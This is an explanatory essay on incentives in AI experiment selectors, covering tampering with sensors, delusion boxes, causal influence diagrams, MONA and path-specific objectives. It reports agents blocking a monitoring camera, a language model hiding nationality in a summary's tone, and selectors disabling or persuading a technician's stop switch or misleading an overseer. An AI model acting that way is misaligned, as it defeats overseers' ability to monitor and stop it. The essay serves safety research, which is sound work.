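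## How does preparing an experiment differ from manipulating what it will show?

A selector that fixes a die in place and one that recalibrates its assay both change the world to control what they will later observe. Either action can raise the selector's score, so the objective alone may not distinguish preparation from tampering.

Preparing an experiment can turn gradually into manipulating its result, because both can involve removing something that would otherwise affect the readings. A laboratory robot could calibrate an assay to correct for instrument drift, seal a sample against dust, or hold a greenhouse at a constant temperature whatever the weather. It could confine the participants in a diet study to a ward where they eat only measured meals, which removes the effect of their own choices. It could also rewire a detector so that it always reads positive, which removes the effect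 of the sample itself.

Three questions help distinguish preparation from manipulation. Does the action make later experiments more informative about a target fixed before the campaign? Does the result still hold for the part of the world the original question was about? Would the people who posed that question accept the change?

### Keeping the target fixed

Calibration makes a pooled test more informative, while rewiring the detector makes the test uninformative. A selector that models both actions correctly therefore has a reason to calibrate but no reason to rewire.

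This works only if the target stays fixed. Suppose a designer scores the selector by how little uncertainty remains about which batch is contaminated now. The robot could eliminate that uncertainty by pouring all eight batches away, since there would be no contaminated batch left to identify. If the question is instead which batch was contaminated on the first of March, pouring them away destroys the evidence and leaves all 3 bits of uncertainty.

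Many objectionable actions still pass this test. Disabling a technician's switch can also raise the information a campaign yields about a fixed target.

### A clear answer about the wrong soil

Suppose we want to know whether a new fertilizer raises or lowers yields on the farms of a wet valley, and both answers are equally likely. Growers spread more fertilizer on wetter ground, and crops also grow better there. Water is therefore a confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and comparing existing fields can't separate its effect from the fertilizer's.

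The robot has trial plots in the valley and can remove the confounding by tossing a coin to decide which plots get fertilizer. Moisture still varies from plot to plot and adds noise to the comparison, so a trial gives the right answer 70% of the time, which yields 0.12 bits. The robot can also drain the plots first. A trial then shows the fertilizer's effect in drained soil with 99% reliability, which yields 0.92 bits. How much this trial shows about the farms depends on how likely the fertilizer is to have the same effect in wet soil.

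| Chance that the two effects agree | Information about drained soil | Information about the farms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 90% | 0.92 bits | 0.51 bits |
| 70% | 0.92 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 50% | 0.92 bits | 0 bits |

Draining is good preparation for a single trial at 90% agreement, but at 50% it makes the trial worthless to the growers. A selector whose model assumes the fertilizer works the same way in all soils will calculate 0.92 bits in every row, so it will always drain.

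Draining the plots too early loses information about the farms, even when the effects in wet and drained soil probably agree. Repeating a drained trial can't reveal whether wet soil behaves the same way, so if there is a 90% chance that the effects agree, no number of drained trials can yield more than 0.53 bits about the farms. Seven undrained trials yield 0.56 bits if their errors are independent. A one-step selector still drains the plots immediately, because a single trial yields 0.51 bits if drained and 0.12 if not. If the robot can't undo the draining, a campaign-level selector that has the farms as its target interferes less because it plans ahead, leaving the plots wet at first and draining them only toward the end.

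Philosophers of science call this a problem of external validity. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, traces the term to Donald Campbell, who in 1957 distinguished it from internal validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this experiment, and external validity concerns which populations, settings and variables the effect generalizes to. Draining the plots improves internal validity but may reduce external validity.

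A trial on drained plots can meet the strict conditions that philosophers set for a clean intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the intervention must fully determine the treatment, must not affect the outcome by any other route, must not share a cause with the outcome, and must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. A drug trial breaks the second condition if receiving a pill helps patients recover even though the drug itself does nothing. A robot would break it by adjusting the scale whenever it weighed a fertilized crop. But if every plot is equally dry and a coin flip determines which ones get fertilizer, the comparison is sound, though only for drained soil.

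Reiss argues that researchers should start with a hypothesis about the system they care about and ask what evidence would support it. On this view, they reason badly when they establish a result in the laboratory first and then ask how far it extends. The last column of the table follows the recommended approach. If the target is the effect on the farms, and the model includes the chance that drained soil differs, the expected information gain already accounts for external validity. But that chance is hard to estimate. Researchers often study a substitute because the real system is hard to study, which also makes it hard to check whether the two differ in ways that matter.

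Isolation can still produce knowledge that holds elsewhere. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that regular behavior usually requires a particular arrangement of parts, shielded from disturbance. A planet follows a perfect ellipse only if nothing besides its star pulls on it. But its capacity to attract other bodies stays the same when more planets are present, and physicists know how to add the forces together. Draining the plots would be harmless if agronomists knew as much about how the effects of water and fertilizer combine.

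An artificial setting is also not a fault in itself. *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter* (Feest, 2022) discusses a 1988 experiment on whether smiling makes people feel happier. Participants held a pen in their teeth, which uses the muscles of a smile, or in their lips, and then rated cartoons. The experimenters told them the study was about coping with an impaired hand, so that they would not recognize the smile. The teeth group found the cartoons slightly funnier. The experimenters had deliberately produced one reaction and suppressed another. Feest argues that such data mislead only when the inference drawn from them relies on a false background assumption. For the drained plots, the relevant assumption is that the fertilizer has the same effect in wet soil.

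### Changing the farms to match the experiment

The robot could make that assumption true by draining the whole valley. Reiss describes a benign version of this strategy, called external validity by engineering. Before the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned radio frequencies, experimenters tested different auction rules in the laboratory, and the real auctions followed the rules that had worked best. The commission wanted to design a new institution, so it intended the real auctions to copy the laboratory.

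If the target is the fertilizer's effect on the growers' farms next year, draining every farm raises the value of one trial from 0.51 bits to 0.92 at 90% agreement. The plan passes both tests that concern information, because the target was fixed in advance and the result will hold for the farms. It fails because the growers want to farm the valley they have and would object. A designer who foresees the problem can define the target as the fertilizer's effect in the valley as it was before the campaign, and draining the farms then doesn't raise the trial's value.

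Consent matters in the same way in the diet study. Measured meals remove the same variation whether the participants agreed to stay on the ward or the robot locked them in.

Acceptance also depends on what people want to know. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes Carl Craver and Talia Dan-Cohen's view that an experimental artifact involves a faulty causal link between the thing studied and the data, and that which links count as faulty depends on what the researcher wants to learn. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram. The sparkles mislead an anatomist, because they are not present in the kidney, but they help a physician find the stones.

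Asking people to approve a change is not a complete safeguard. The agronomists who posed the question may accept a change that harms the growers, and a selector may get approval by reporting only the 0.92 bits about drained soil when it would be refused if it also reported the last column of the table. People can also reject sound work. Dan-Cohen became interested in artifacts after watching synthetic biologists struggle for months to convince reviewers that their main result was not an artifact.

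### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied an extreme form of tampering in the same paper as their mortal agents. They placed a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on what the inner environment returns, and the agent sees only the program's output.

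A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. At first it may doubt that the box exists. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing, and that rewards without tampering average 0.5. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box by the time P passes two-thirds.

A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a particular pattern of observations, has the box produce that pattern. Its score halves with each step of delay, so if faking the pattern takes two steps and achieving it takes five, the agent uses the box once P exceeds one-eighth. A prediction-seeking agent, which is scored on forecasting its observations correctly, has the box produce something easy to forecast, such as endless zeros. Both agents lose their real observations by doing this, while the reward-seeking agent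 needs to overwrite only its reward and can still observe the rest of the world.

When the knowledge-seeking agent writes the output itself, all environments that contain a box predict the same output, so the agent can't tell them apart. It needs observations from the inner environment to distinguish them. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use" the box, which doesn't rule out trying the box to find out how it works.

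Ring and Orseau's argument is for an idealized version of this agent that already knows the true environment when it forecasts the effects of its actions. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the conditions that the box cannot produce uniformly random observations and that the agent cannot predict the world outside. The first condition matters because Ring and Orseau's agent seeks entropy, which a random box would supply endlessly.

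An agent that seeks information gain does not need the first condition. A box that sees only the reading y, and not the target, can't add information about the target, whatever program it runs:

I(θ; d(y)) ≤ I(θ; y)

Here d(y) is the output of the box. This is the data-processing inequality. If a pooled test with a drifting assay yields 0.53 bits, the box can only preserve or reduce that amount. Calibration can raise it to 1 bit because it changes how the instrument produces the reading. A selector that knows about the tampering and counts only information about the target therefore never gains by tampering with a reading after the instrument has produced it.

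Hibbard proposes protecting agents with other goals in a similar way, by defining their utility on their learned model of the world instead of on their observations. In an example from *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, three hidden variables follow a fixed cycle, except that one of them has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent can watch two of them and scores when its action matches the third. It can overwrite its observations, but it would then miss the flips and lose track of the cycle, so tampering lowers its score. Hibbard supports the proposal with examples, not a general proof, and the agent fails if nothing in its learned model matches the designer's description of the goal.

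Expected information gain already has this form, because its target is a variable in the selector's model, not an observation. The protection therefore depends on the model describing the instrument correctly.

### When the model misses the tampering

Suppose the robot's cleaning fluid has jammed the detector so that it always reads positive, but the selector's model still treats the assay as exact. The selector tests four of the eight batches together, then two of those four, then one of those two. All three results are positive, so the selector records a gain of 3 bits and names the batch it happened to include in all three tests. That batch is the right one only one time in eight.

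*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) defines a model as misspecified when no value of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. The model here is misspecified if the detector jams, because none of the eight possible targets describes a jammed detector. Changes to stored results can cause the same problem. Orseau and Ring point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, which can change it. If something flips the first stored result, the selector discards the four batches that include the contaminated one and searches the clean ones.

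In these cases the selector has no reason to cause the fault, because it doesn't foresee it. A system that learns by trial and error might have a reason. Suppose a designer rewards it for the recorded drop in entropy, and it tests a batch that is equally likely to be contaminated or clean. It runs the test three times, using an assay with an error rate of 10% in its model. A working assay yields 0.86 bits on average, because the results sometimes conflict. A jammed detector gives the same result every time, which yields 0.985 bits. Training could therefore favor jamming the detector, as long as the model used to calculate the reward is never updated to include the fault. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The simulated vehicles and the language models described earlier had no way to alter their sensors.

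Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) describe a method that offers some protection against wrong models in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*. The method treats design as a game in which the experimenter chooses how to pick experiments, and an adversary then chooses the true process that makes the results least informative, within a set distance of the experimenter's model. The best response includes a more cautious version of Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power α between 0 and 1. With α at one-half, a result that is nine times as likely under one hypothesis as under another counts as only three times as likely, so it raises a 50% probability for the first hypothesis to 75% instead of 90%.

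This doesn't help if the assay is exact in the model, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged. The adversary can't choose a jammed detector either, because the method excludes any process that could produce results that have zero probability under the model.

The selector can detect the fault if its model allows for one. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that the detector is jammed. Three positive results raise this to 30%, because a working detector would produce them only one time in eight. Testing clean water would then show whether the detector works and yield 0.66 bits about which batch is contaminated. If the model rules out a jammed detector, this test has an expected information gain of zero, so the selector has no reason to run it.

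## What do causal influence diagrams say about one-step and campaign-level selectors?

So far, each incentive has depended on quantities specific to a particular laboratory, such as the number of steps left or the error rate of an assay. A causal influence diagram shows only what affects what, without these quantities. This is often enough to rule out an incentive, because a selector can't gain from changing something that doesn't affect its score.

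### Nodes, arrows and control incentives

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities it tries to maximize, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it chooses.

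*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The diagram has arrows to fitness from the recommendation and from physical activity. The program receives only a step count as evidence of activity, so there are also arrows from activity to the step count and from the step count to the recommendation.

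Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behavior of systems trained to maximize an objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

An agent has a reason to control something only if control would be both useful and possible. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no move that brings this about. The 2019 definition of an incentive counted such cases, which Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, identified as a shortcoming. The 2021 definition leaves them out. It says that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some other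 decision d for which

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent knows when it chooses, and U is its total utility. X_d is the value X would have had under decision d, and U(X_d) is the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision still affected everything else.

In the laboratory with four unread switches and two steps left, the best plan is to build the instrument and then read three switches, for a total of 3 bits. Suppose the robot spends the first step building, but the instrument is missing afterwards, as it would have been if the robot had run a test instead. The robot then reads only one switch, for a total of 1 bit. Because the presence of the instrument changes the total, a campaign-level selector has a control incentive on it.

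Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone shows where such incentives can arise. A diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path, which follows the arrows forward, runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. Whenever the path exists, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes the incentive real.

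The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to change what the user thinks. The proposed redesign scores the system on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions has no effect on the score.

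### Two experiments in one diagram

The shortest campaign that can show the difference between the two kinds of selector has two experiments. Its diagram needs these nodes:

- θ is the target.
- D₁ and D₂ are the designs of the two experiments.
- Y₁ and Y₂ are their outcomes.
- S₂ is the physical state of the laboratory at the second experiment.
- R records whether the campaign is still running by then.
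- U₁ and U₂ are the information gained from the first and second experiments.

The first outcome depends on the target and the first design, so Y₁ has arrows from θ and D₁. The first design also affects the later laboratory and whether the campaign continues, so D₁ has arrows to S₂ and R. The second outcome depends on θ, D₂ and S₂. It also depends on R, because a stopped campaign produces no second outcome. U₁ has arrows from the first design and its outcome. U₂ has arrows from the second design, its outcome and S₂. It also has arrows from D₁ and Y₁, because these determine what the selector knew before the second experiment.

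No arrow runs from θ to either design, because the selector can't observe the target. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues represented an agent's uncertainty about how its environment works in the same way, as an unobserved node with a prior probability for each possible value.

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but this diagram has two. The usual solution is to fix a rule for the later decision in advance. D₂ then becomes a chance node, with arrows from everything the rule uses: the first design and outcome, the state of the laboratory, and whether the campaign is running. For example, the rule might be to use the best available instrument on switches the robot has not yet read.

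A one-step selector optimizes only U₁. The arrows out of S₂ and R all lead toward the second experiment, so no path through either node reaches U₁. A campaign-level selector also optimizes U₂, which it can influence through the paths D₁ → S₂ → Y₂ → U₂ and D₁ → R → Y₂ → U₂.

| Node | One-step selector | Campaign-level selector |
|---|---|---|
| First outcome, Y₁ | Incentive possible | Incentive possible |
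| Later physical state, S₂ | None | Incentive possible |
| Campaign still running, R | None | Incentive possible |
| Second outcome, Y₂ | None | Incentive possible |
| Target, θ | None | None |

Both selectors can have a control incentive on the first outcome. The robot gains 1 bit by reading a switch, but it would gain nothing if reading gave the blank result that building would have produced. Choosing an informative test and rewiring the detector are both ways of controlling the outcome, and the same path, D₁ → Y₁ → U₁, represents both.

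Neither selector has a control incentive on θ, but only because no arrow in the diagram leads there from D₁, so the selector has no means of influencing it. Control of the target would be useful if it were possible. A selector that could decide which batch was contaminated could choose the one it was about to test and score 3 bits, provided the scoring still treated all eight batches as equally likely.

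*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. Its method, also called MONA, trains an agent to maximize its immediate reward plus an approval score from an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be later. When the agent acts, it has control incentives on the current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent, which maximizes its total reward, also has control incentives on all later states and rewards.

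The MONA paper tested the difference in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers intend the agent to push in one box, but there are two. Agents that planned far enough ahead used a box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent, whose approval scores came from a policy that behaved as intended, did not block the camera.

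Blocking the camera changes the physical state and keeps the episode running, so it uses both of the paths that adding U₂ opens. However, the agent was scored in points rather than information.

### A target that the selector can change

Suppose the experiments are meant to find out which batches are currently contaminated, and the robot can contaminate a batch itself. We then represent the target with two nodes, θ₁ before the first step and θ₂ at the second experiment, with arrows from θ₁ and D₁ to θ₂ and from θ₂ to the second outcome, Y₂. This creates the path D₁ → θ₂ → Y₂ → U₂, so a campaign-level selector can have a control incentive on the target. A one-step selector still has none, unless a single action both changes the target and measures it.

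Whether the incentive is real depends on how the designer calculates the information. Suppose the calculation always assumes that exactly one of the eight batches is contaminated, with equal probability for each, and leaves out anything the robot has done. Two pooled tests then score 2 bits. Testing the first batch alone would score 0.54 bits on average, but if the robot contaminates that batch beforehand, the test is certain to be positive and scores 3 bits. The selector therefore has a control incentive on the target. If the calculation takes the contamination into account, the positive result has probability 1 and scores 0 bits.

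In the case of the die under a cup, the selector knows which face is up, shakes the cup, looks, and gains 2.58 bits. By the definition, it has no control incentive on the face, even though it shook the cup to gain information. If the die showed the face it would have shown without the shake, the selector would still consider all six faces equally likely because it had shaken the cup. Looking would still yield 2.58 bits, so its utility would be unchanged.

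The incentive is on the selector's own uncertainty. If we add a node for its uncertainty before it looks, with an arrow to U₂, shaking the cup raises that node's value from 0 bits to 2.58. Without this rise, looking would yield no information. A diagram of an information-seeking system therefore needs nodes both for what the system is uncertain about and for how uncertain it is. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses another entropy objective. This definition would class that objective's influence as an accidental side effect, so the paper proposes a broader definition that includes it.

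If the question is which batch was contaminated on the first of March, the path to the target disappears, because nothing the robot does now can affect θ₁. The path from D₁ through the batches' present condition to U₂ remains, because the batches are still the evidence about March. Their condition therefore acts as part of the physical state.

A short horizon doesn't help when one action both influences the correct answer and earns the reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct predictions. If people trust the system, predicting that a company will go bankrupt may scare off its investors and make the prediction come true. The causal path runs from the prediction through the state of the world to the reward.

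Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a remedy in which a coin toss decides whether people read each answer. If they read it, the reward is always zero. If nobody reads it, the system is rewarded for accuracy. Causal influence diagrams show that both cases cut the path from the answer through its readers to the reward, but at different points.

### What the diagram leaves out

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Securing a campaign against a 10% risk per step was worth 0.10 bits with two bits unread and about 90 bits with a hundred unread. The diagram is the same in both cases, and also when the robot has already read every switch and the incentive is zero. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues noted that diagrams can overestimate incentives in this way. They expected exceptions, where there is a path but no incentive, to be rare, because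 a similar theorem about statistical dependence holds for almost all probability distributions. But if a selector has a limited target and its tests are exact, every successful campaign ends in such an exception.

The path through R also doesn't show whether an action is harmful, since installing a backup pump and disabling a technician's switch both act through R. To tell them apart, a designer has to replace R with separate nodes for the pump and the technician's decision.

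The absence of a path doesn't rule out harm either. A one-step selector uses the only dose of a rare reagent on its first test, although it has no control incentive on the dose. This leaves the laboratory without the reagent for later tests, but as a side effect, which the definition of a control incentive deliberately excludes.

Fixing a rule for the second decision can hide an incentive. Suppose the rule is to run the basic test whatever instruments are available. Building then yields 0 bits followed by 1, so the selector has no incentive to obtain the instrument and never builds it. If the selector can choose both steps together, building becomes worthwhile again. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, with paths that run through both experiments.

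The conclusions depend on which arrows the diagram includes. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that predict the same outcomes for every policy, although only one contains the arrow that reveals the incentive. In the laboratory example, a designer could similarly draw an arrow directly from D₁ to Y₂ and leave out the arrow from the instrument. The predictions would all be correct because building always produces a working instrument, but the diagram would no longer show the control incentive on the instrument.

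*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for building influence diagrams from a causal graph. The procedure adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, and connects that node to the variable and to whatever the variable directly affects. A variable that matters only for its effects gets no utility node but stays in the causal graph. This makes building the diagrams more systematic, though someone still has to supply a correct causal graph.

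Real systems can also find causal paths that the diagram omits. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues cited a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. A diagram based on the rules of the game would have no arrow from the controller to the program.

A correct diagram of the laboratory may still not match the selector's beliefs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention using a diagram of what the agent believes. Intention in this sense is about why a particular agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive depends on what optimal policies gain from influencing a variable. Both require a path from the decision through the variable to utility.

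The paper also proposes inferring intention from behavior by guaranteeing the outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent acts differently. In CoinRun, a video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there.

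A designer could use this test on a selector. If the selector builds an instrument to use it, it should not build one when someone has already supplied it. If it disables a technician's switch to keep the campaign running, it should leave the switch alone when it knows nobody will use the switch.

### Removing a path from the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to keep a long-term objective without rewarding every means of achieving it. The designer marks part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as delicate, meaning that a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The agent then evaluates each action on the assumption that the delicate part will develop as it would have under some default behavior. This objective is path-specific because it counts an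 action's effects along some causal paths and ignores the rest.

In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate state (here, the person's position) even though it has no incentive to cause them.

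In the laboratory with four switches, suppose a designer marks the whole later physical state S₂ as delicate. With two steps left, the selector evaluates the second step as if nobody had built the instrument. It therefore scores building at 0 + 1 = 1 bit and testing at both steps at 2 bits. It tests, as a one-step selector would, and gets 2 bits instead of the 3 it could have had by building.

Such a selector still plans better than a one-step selector when only its knowledge has to carry over, because the path from the first outcome through the second design remains open. In the diagnosis task, it would therefore still run the test that reveals the patient's context and then choose the right block of disease tests.

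Removing the path removes the selector's reason to conserve its own reagent as well as its reason to steal more. Suppose the single dose of reagent counts as delicate, and by default it remains unused. The selector then evaluates the second step as if the dose were still available, even after using it in the first. Using the dose first and saving it for the second step therefore both score 3 bits, although using it first actually yields only 2.5.

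The designer can reduce these drawbacks by splitting the physical state into smaller parts. The score could keep the paths through calibration and the laboratory's own supplies, and leave out those through other people's equipment and the technician's decisions. But the designer has to identify the delicate parts in advance, and any path they overlook still counts toward the score.

The same choice arises for the running node. Suppose the 10% risk in the securing example comes from a technician, and the robot could remove it by spending one step persuading the technician never to stop the campaign. With ten steps left, persuasion yields 9 bits and testing throughout yields 6.51. If the designer removes the path through the technician's decision, the robot evaluates its later tests as if the 10% risk remained. Persuasion then scores 5.51 bits, so the robot tests instead. A backup pump would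 lose its value in the same way if the designer removed every path through R.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyzes a version of this idea called causal indifference. The agent prepares for both an instruction to stop and an instruction to continue, and ignores its own influence on which one it will get. It has no incentive to manipulate the instruction and has a reason to remain able to obey it. But it also has no incentive to make sure that the person giving the instruction is well informed. A robot with this objective would have no reason to tell the technician about a fault that should end the campaign.

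Path-specific objectives also don't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested them in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever articles they see. The method slowed but didn't stop the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive to influence the delicate part is enough for safety only if a system without that incentive leaves the part largely unharmed.

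The score is also difficult to estimate, because the designer needs to know what would happen if the delicate part followed the default while everything else responded to the agent's action. Beyond a single step, the designer generally can't learn this from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions. A designer can approximate the default by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or by holding it at its current value.

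MONA instead lets an overseer approve useful preparation. If the overseer values building the instrument at 2 bits, a one-step selector scores building at 2 bits (0 from immediate information plus 2 from approval) and a test at 1 bit, so it builds. The selector now has a control incentive on the approval, so it could gain by misleading the overseer. It will also miss preparation that the overseer doesn't recognize as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, and an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it.

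The overseer also has to judge the plan without looking at its results. In one of the MONA experiments, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the resulting summary to decide whether to approve the loan. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval score on a fixed copy's decisions, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because fixing the later policy had not removed the path to the later reward.

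## Is a one-step selector free of these incentives?

A one-step selector never calibrated its assay, built the instrument or secured its campaign, and in the causal influence diagram it had no incentive to control the later laboratory or the campaign's survival. Scoring one experiment at a time can therefore keep an information seeker from acquiring resources and protecting itself, but only if a single experiment can't contain much preparation and training on a one-step score produces a one-step selector. Even then, a selector that ignores the future can do a different kind of damage.

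### Where one step ends

In the laboratory with four unread switches, suppose the designer adds "build the instrument and read three switches with it" to the list of options as a single design. The one-step selector then builds the instrument, with no change to its objective, because this design yields 3 bits and the basic test yields 1.

A one-step selector may even build when a planner would not. If building took five steps, the combined design would take six, and in that time the robot could read all four switches with basic tests. A campaign-level selector would therefore test, but the one-step selector would still build, because the combined design yields 3 bits and a basic test yields only 1. Dividing each design's information by its duration corrects this mistake. The selector would still build the original instrument, though, because that combined design takes two steps and yields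 1.5 bits per step.

Securing a campaign works the same way. At a 10% risk per step, securing first was worthwhile with six steps left, so a one-step selector that chooses among six-action protocols would secure the campaign first. If those protocols can include disabling the technician's switch, the selector has a reason to disable it. If a single design can cover the whole campaign, including how to respond to each result, the one-step selector and the campaign-level selector make the same choices.

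Designers often decide where a step ends for convenience. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends methods that choose sequences of actions when changes to the specimen or apparatus affect the later options. A designer could treat each such sequence as one experiment, and a language model that writes its own protocols could add preparatory steps to any protocol. A selector can't add steps if it has to choose from a fixed menu, as in the selection task of *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), where it picks one experiment at a time from a pool of 16.

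### Ending the campaign for a tenth of a bit

Suppose ten steps remain, and the selector can choose between a test that yields 1.1 bits but ends the campaign and ordinary tests that yield 1 bit each. A campaign-level selector runs the ordinary tests and gains 10 bits, while a one-step selector chooses the test that ends the campaign because it yields 0.1 bits more than an ordinary test.

If at every step the most informative test has a one-in-ten chance of being of this destructive kind, the one-step selector gathers only about 10 bits on average, however long the campaign could have lasted. A planner would avoid these tests, giving up 0.1 bits each time.

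Planning ahead gives a selector a reason to protect only what it will need later. If the 1.1-bit test instead released a solvent into the drains without affecting the laboratory, both selectors would run it. Both would also have a reason to remove a shield that protects the technicians but blurs the next reading, if they could remove it without using a separate step.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the one-step rule among the approximations that practical systems need, because the ideal plan takes too much computation. It recommends that the objective also include the scarcity of samples, the chance that an experiment fails, and safety and environmental risks. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 bits on the destructive test would make the selector run the ordinary one.

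If the penalty applies whenever the campaign ends, whatever the cause, it can restore the incentive that the short horizon removed. Suppose the penalty is 12 bits and the risk of termination is 10%. An ordinary test then scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while securing the campaign scores 0, so the one-step selector secures its campaign.

### How training can bring the future back

A system can act to raise its later scores even if its designer gave it a one-step objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't, and they tested which training methods lead the learner to act on it.

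In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move and gets these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection earns half a point more now but lowers the next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, so one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained agents on the present reward only, so they wanted the agents to defect.

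In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero next time, which makes it easier to predict. A program fails the test if it gives up accuracy now for this later advantage.

Ordinary training almost never revealed the hidden incentives. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this addition, large populations often failed both tests, even though the score still counted only immediate results.

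Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The replacement step can reward behavior that pays off over a longer period than any single learner considers. It can also select for cooperation through a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and so has a better score. The second reason would explain why agents failed even when replacement followed every move.

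The correlation can mislead a learner even without any replacement. Krueger and colleagues trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. The two actions therefore looked about equally good.

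As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner made a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive got the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behavior nearly to the level seen with ordinary training in both tests, though small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further.

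Experiment selectors could be affected in the same way, though Krueger and colleagues didn't test any. Suppose a company runs a hundred selectors, each in its own four-switch laboratory and each trained on the information from its next experiment. After every second step, the company replaces the selectors that have the lowest latest scores with copies of the highest scorers. A selector that happened to build the instrument at the first step scores 3 bits at the second, while the others score 1, so building the instrument becomes more common. A selector whose campaign has ended has no score and isn't copied, so the procedure also favors selectors that happened to protect their campaigns.

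Later experiments suggest that a one-step reward usually produces one-step behavior if nothing else selects for planning ahead. The language model that Kriz and colleagues trained on a one-step reward behaved this way, as did the MONA agent of Farquhar and colleagues. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) tested this more directly in *Agentic In-Context Learning*. Their models had to identify a hidden answer using noisy tests, each of which carried a penalty. They could stop and answer at any time. The task was small enough to calculate the best plan exactly.

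Wu and colleagues rewarded some models only for the final answer, reducing the reward according to the cost of the tests. They gave others a one-step reward for how much each test improved their ability to answer, minus its cost. They compared the models' choices with several reference rules in situations where those rules disagreed. Models trained on the final outcome came closest to the optimal planner, and those trained on the one-step reward came closest to a rule that considers only the next test. A small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, showed the same difference, including when the researchers reworded the task.

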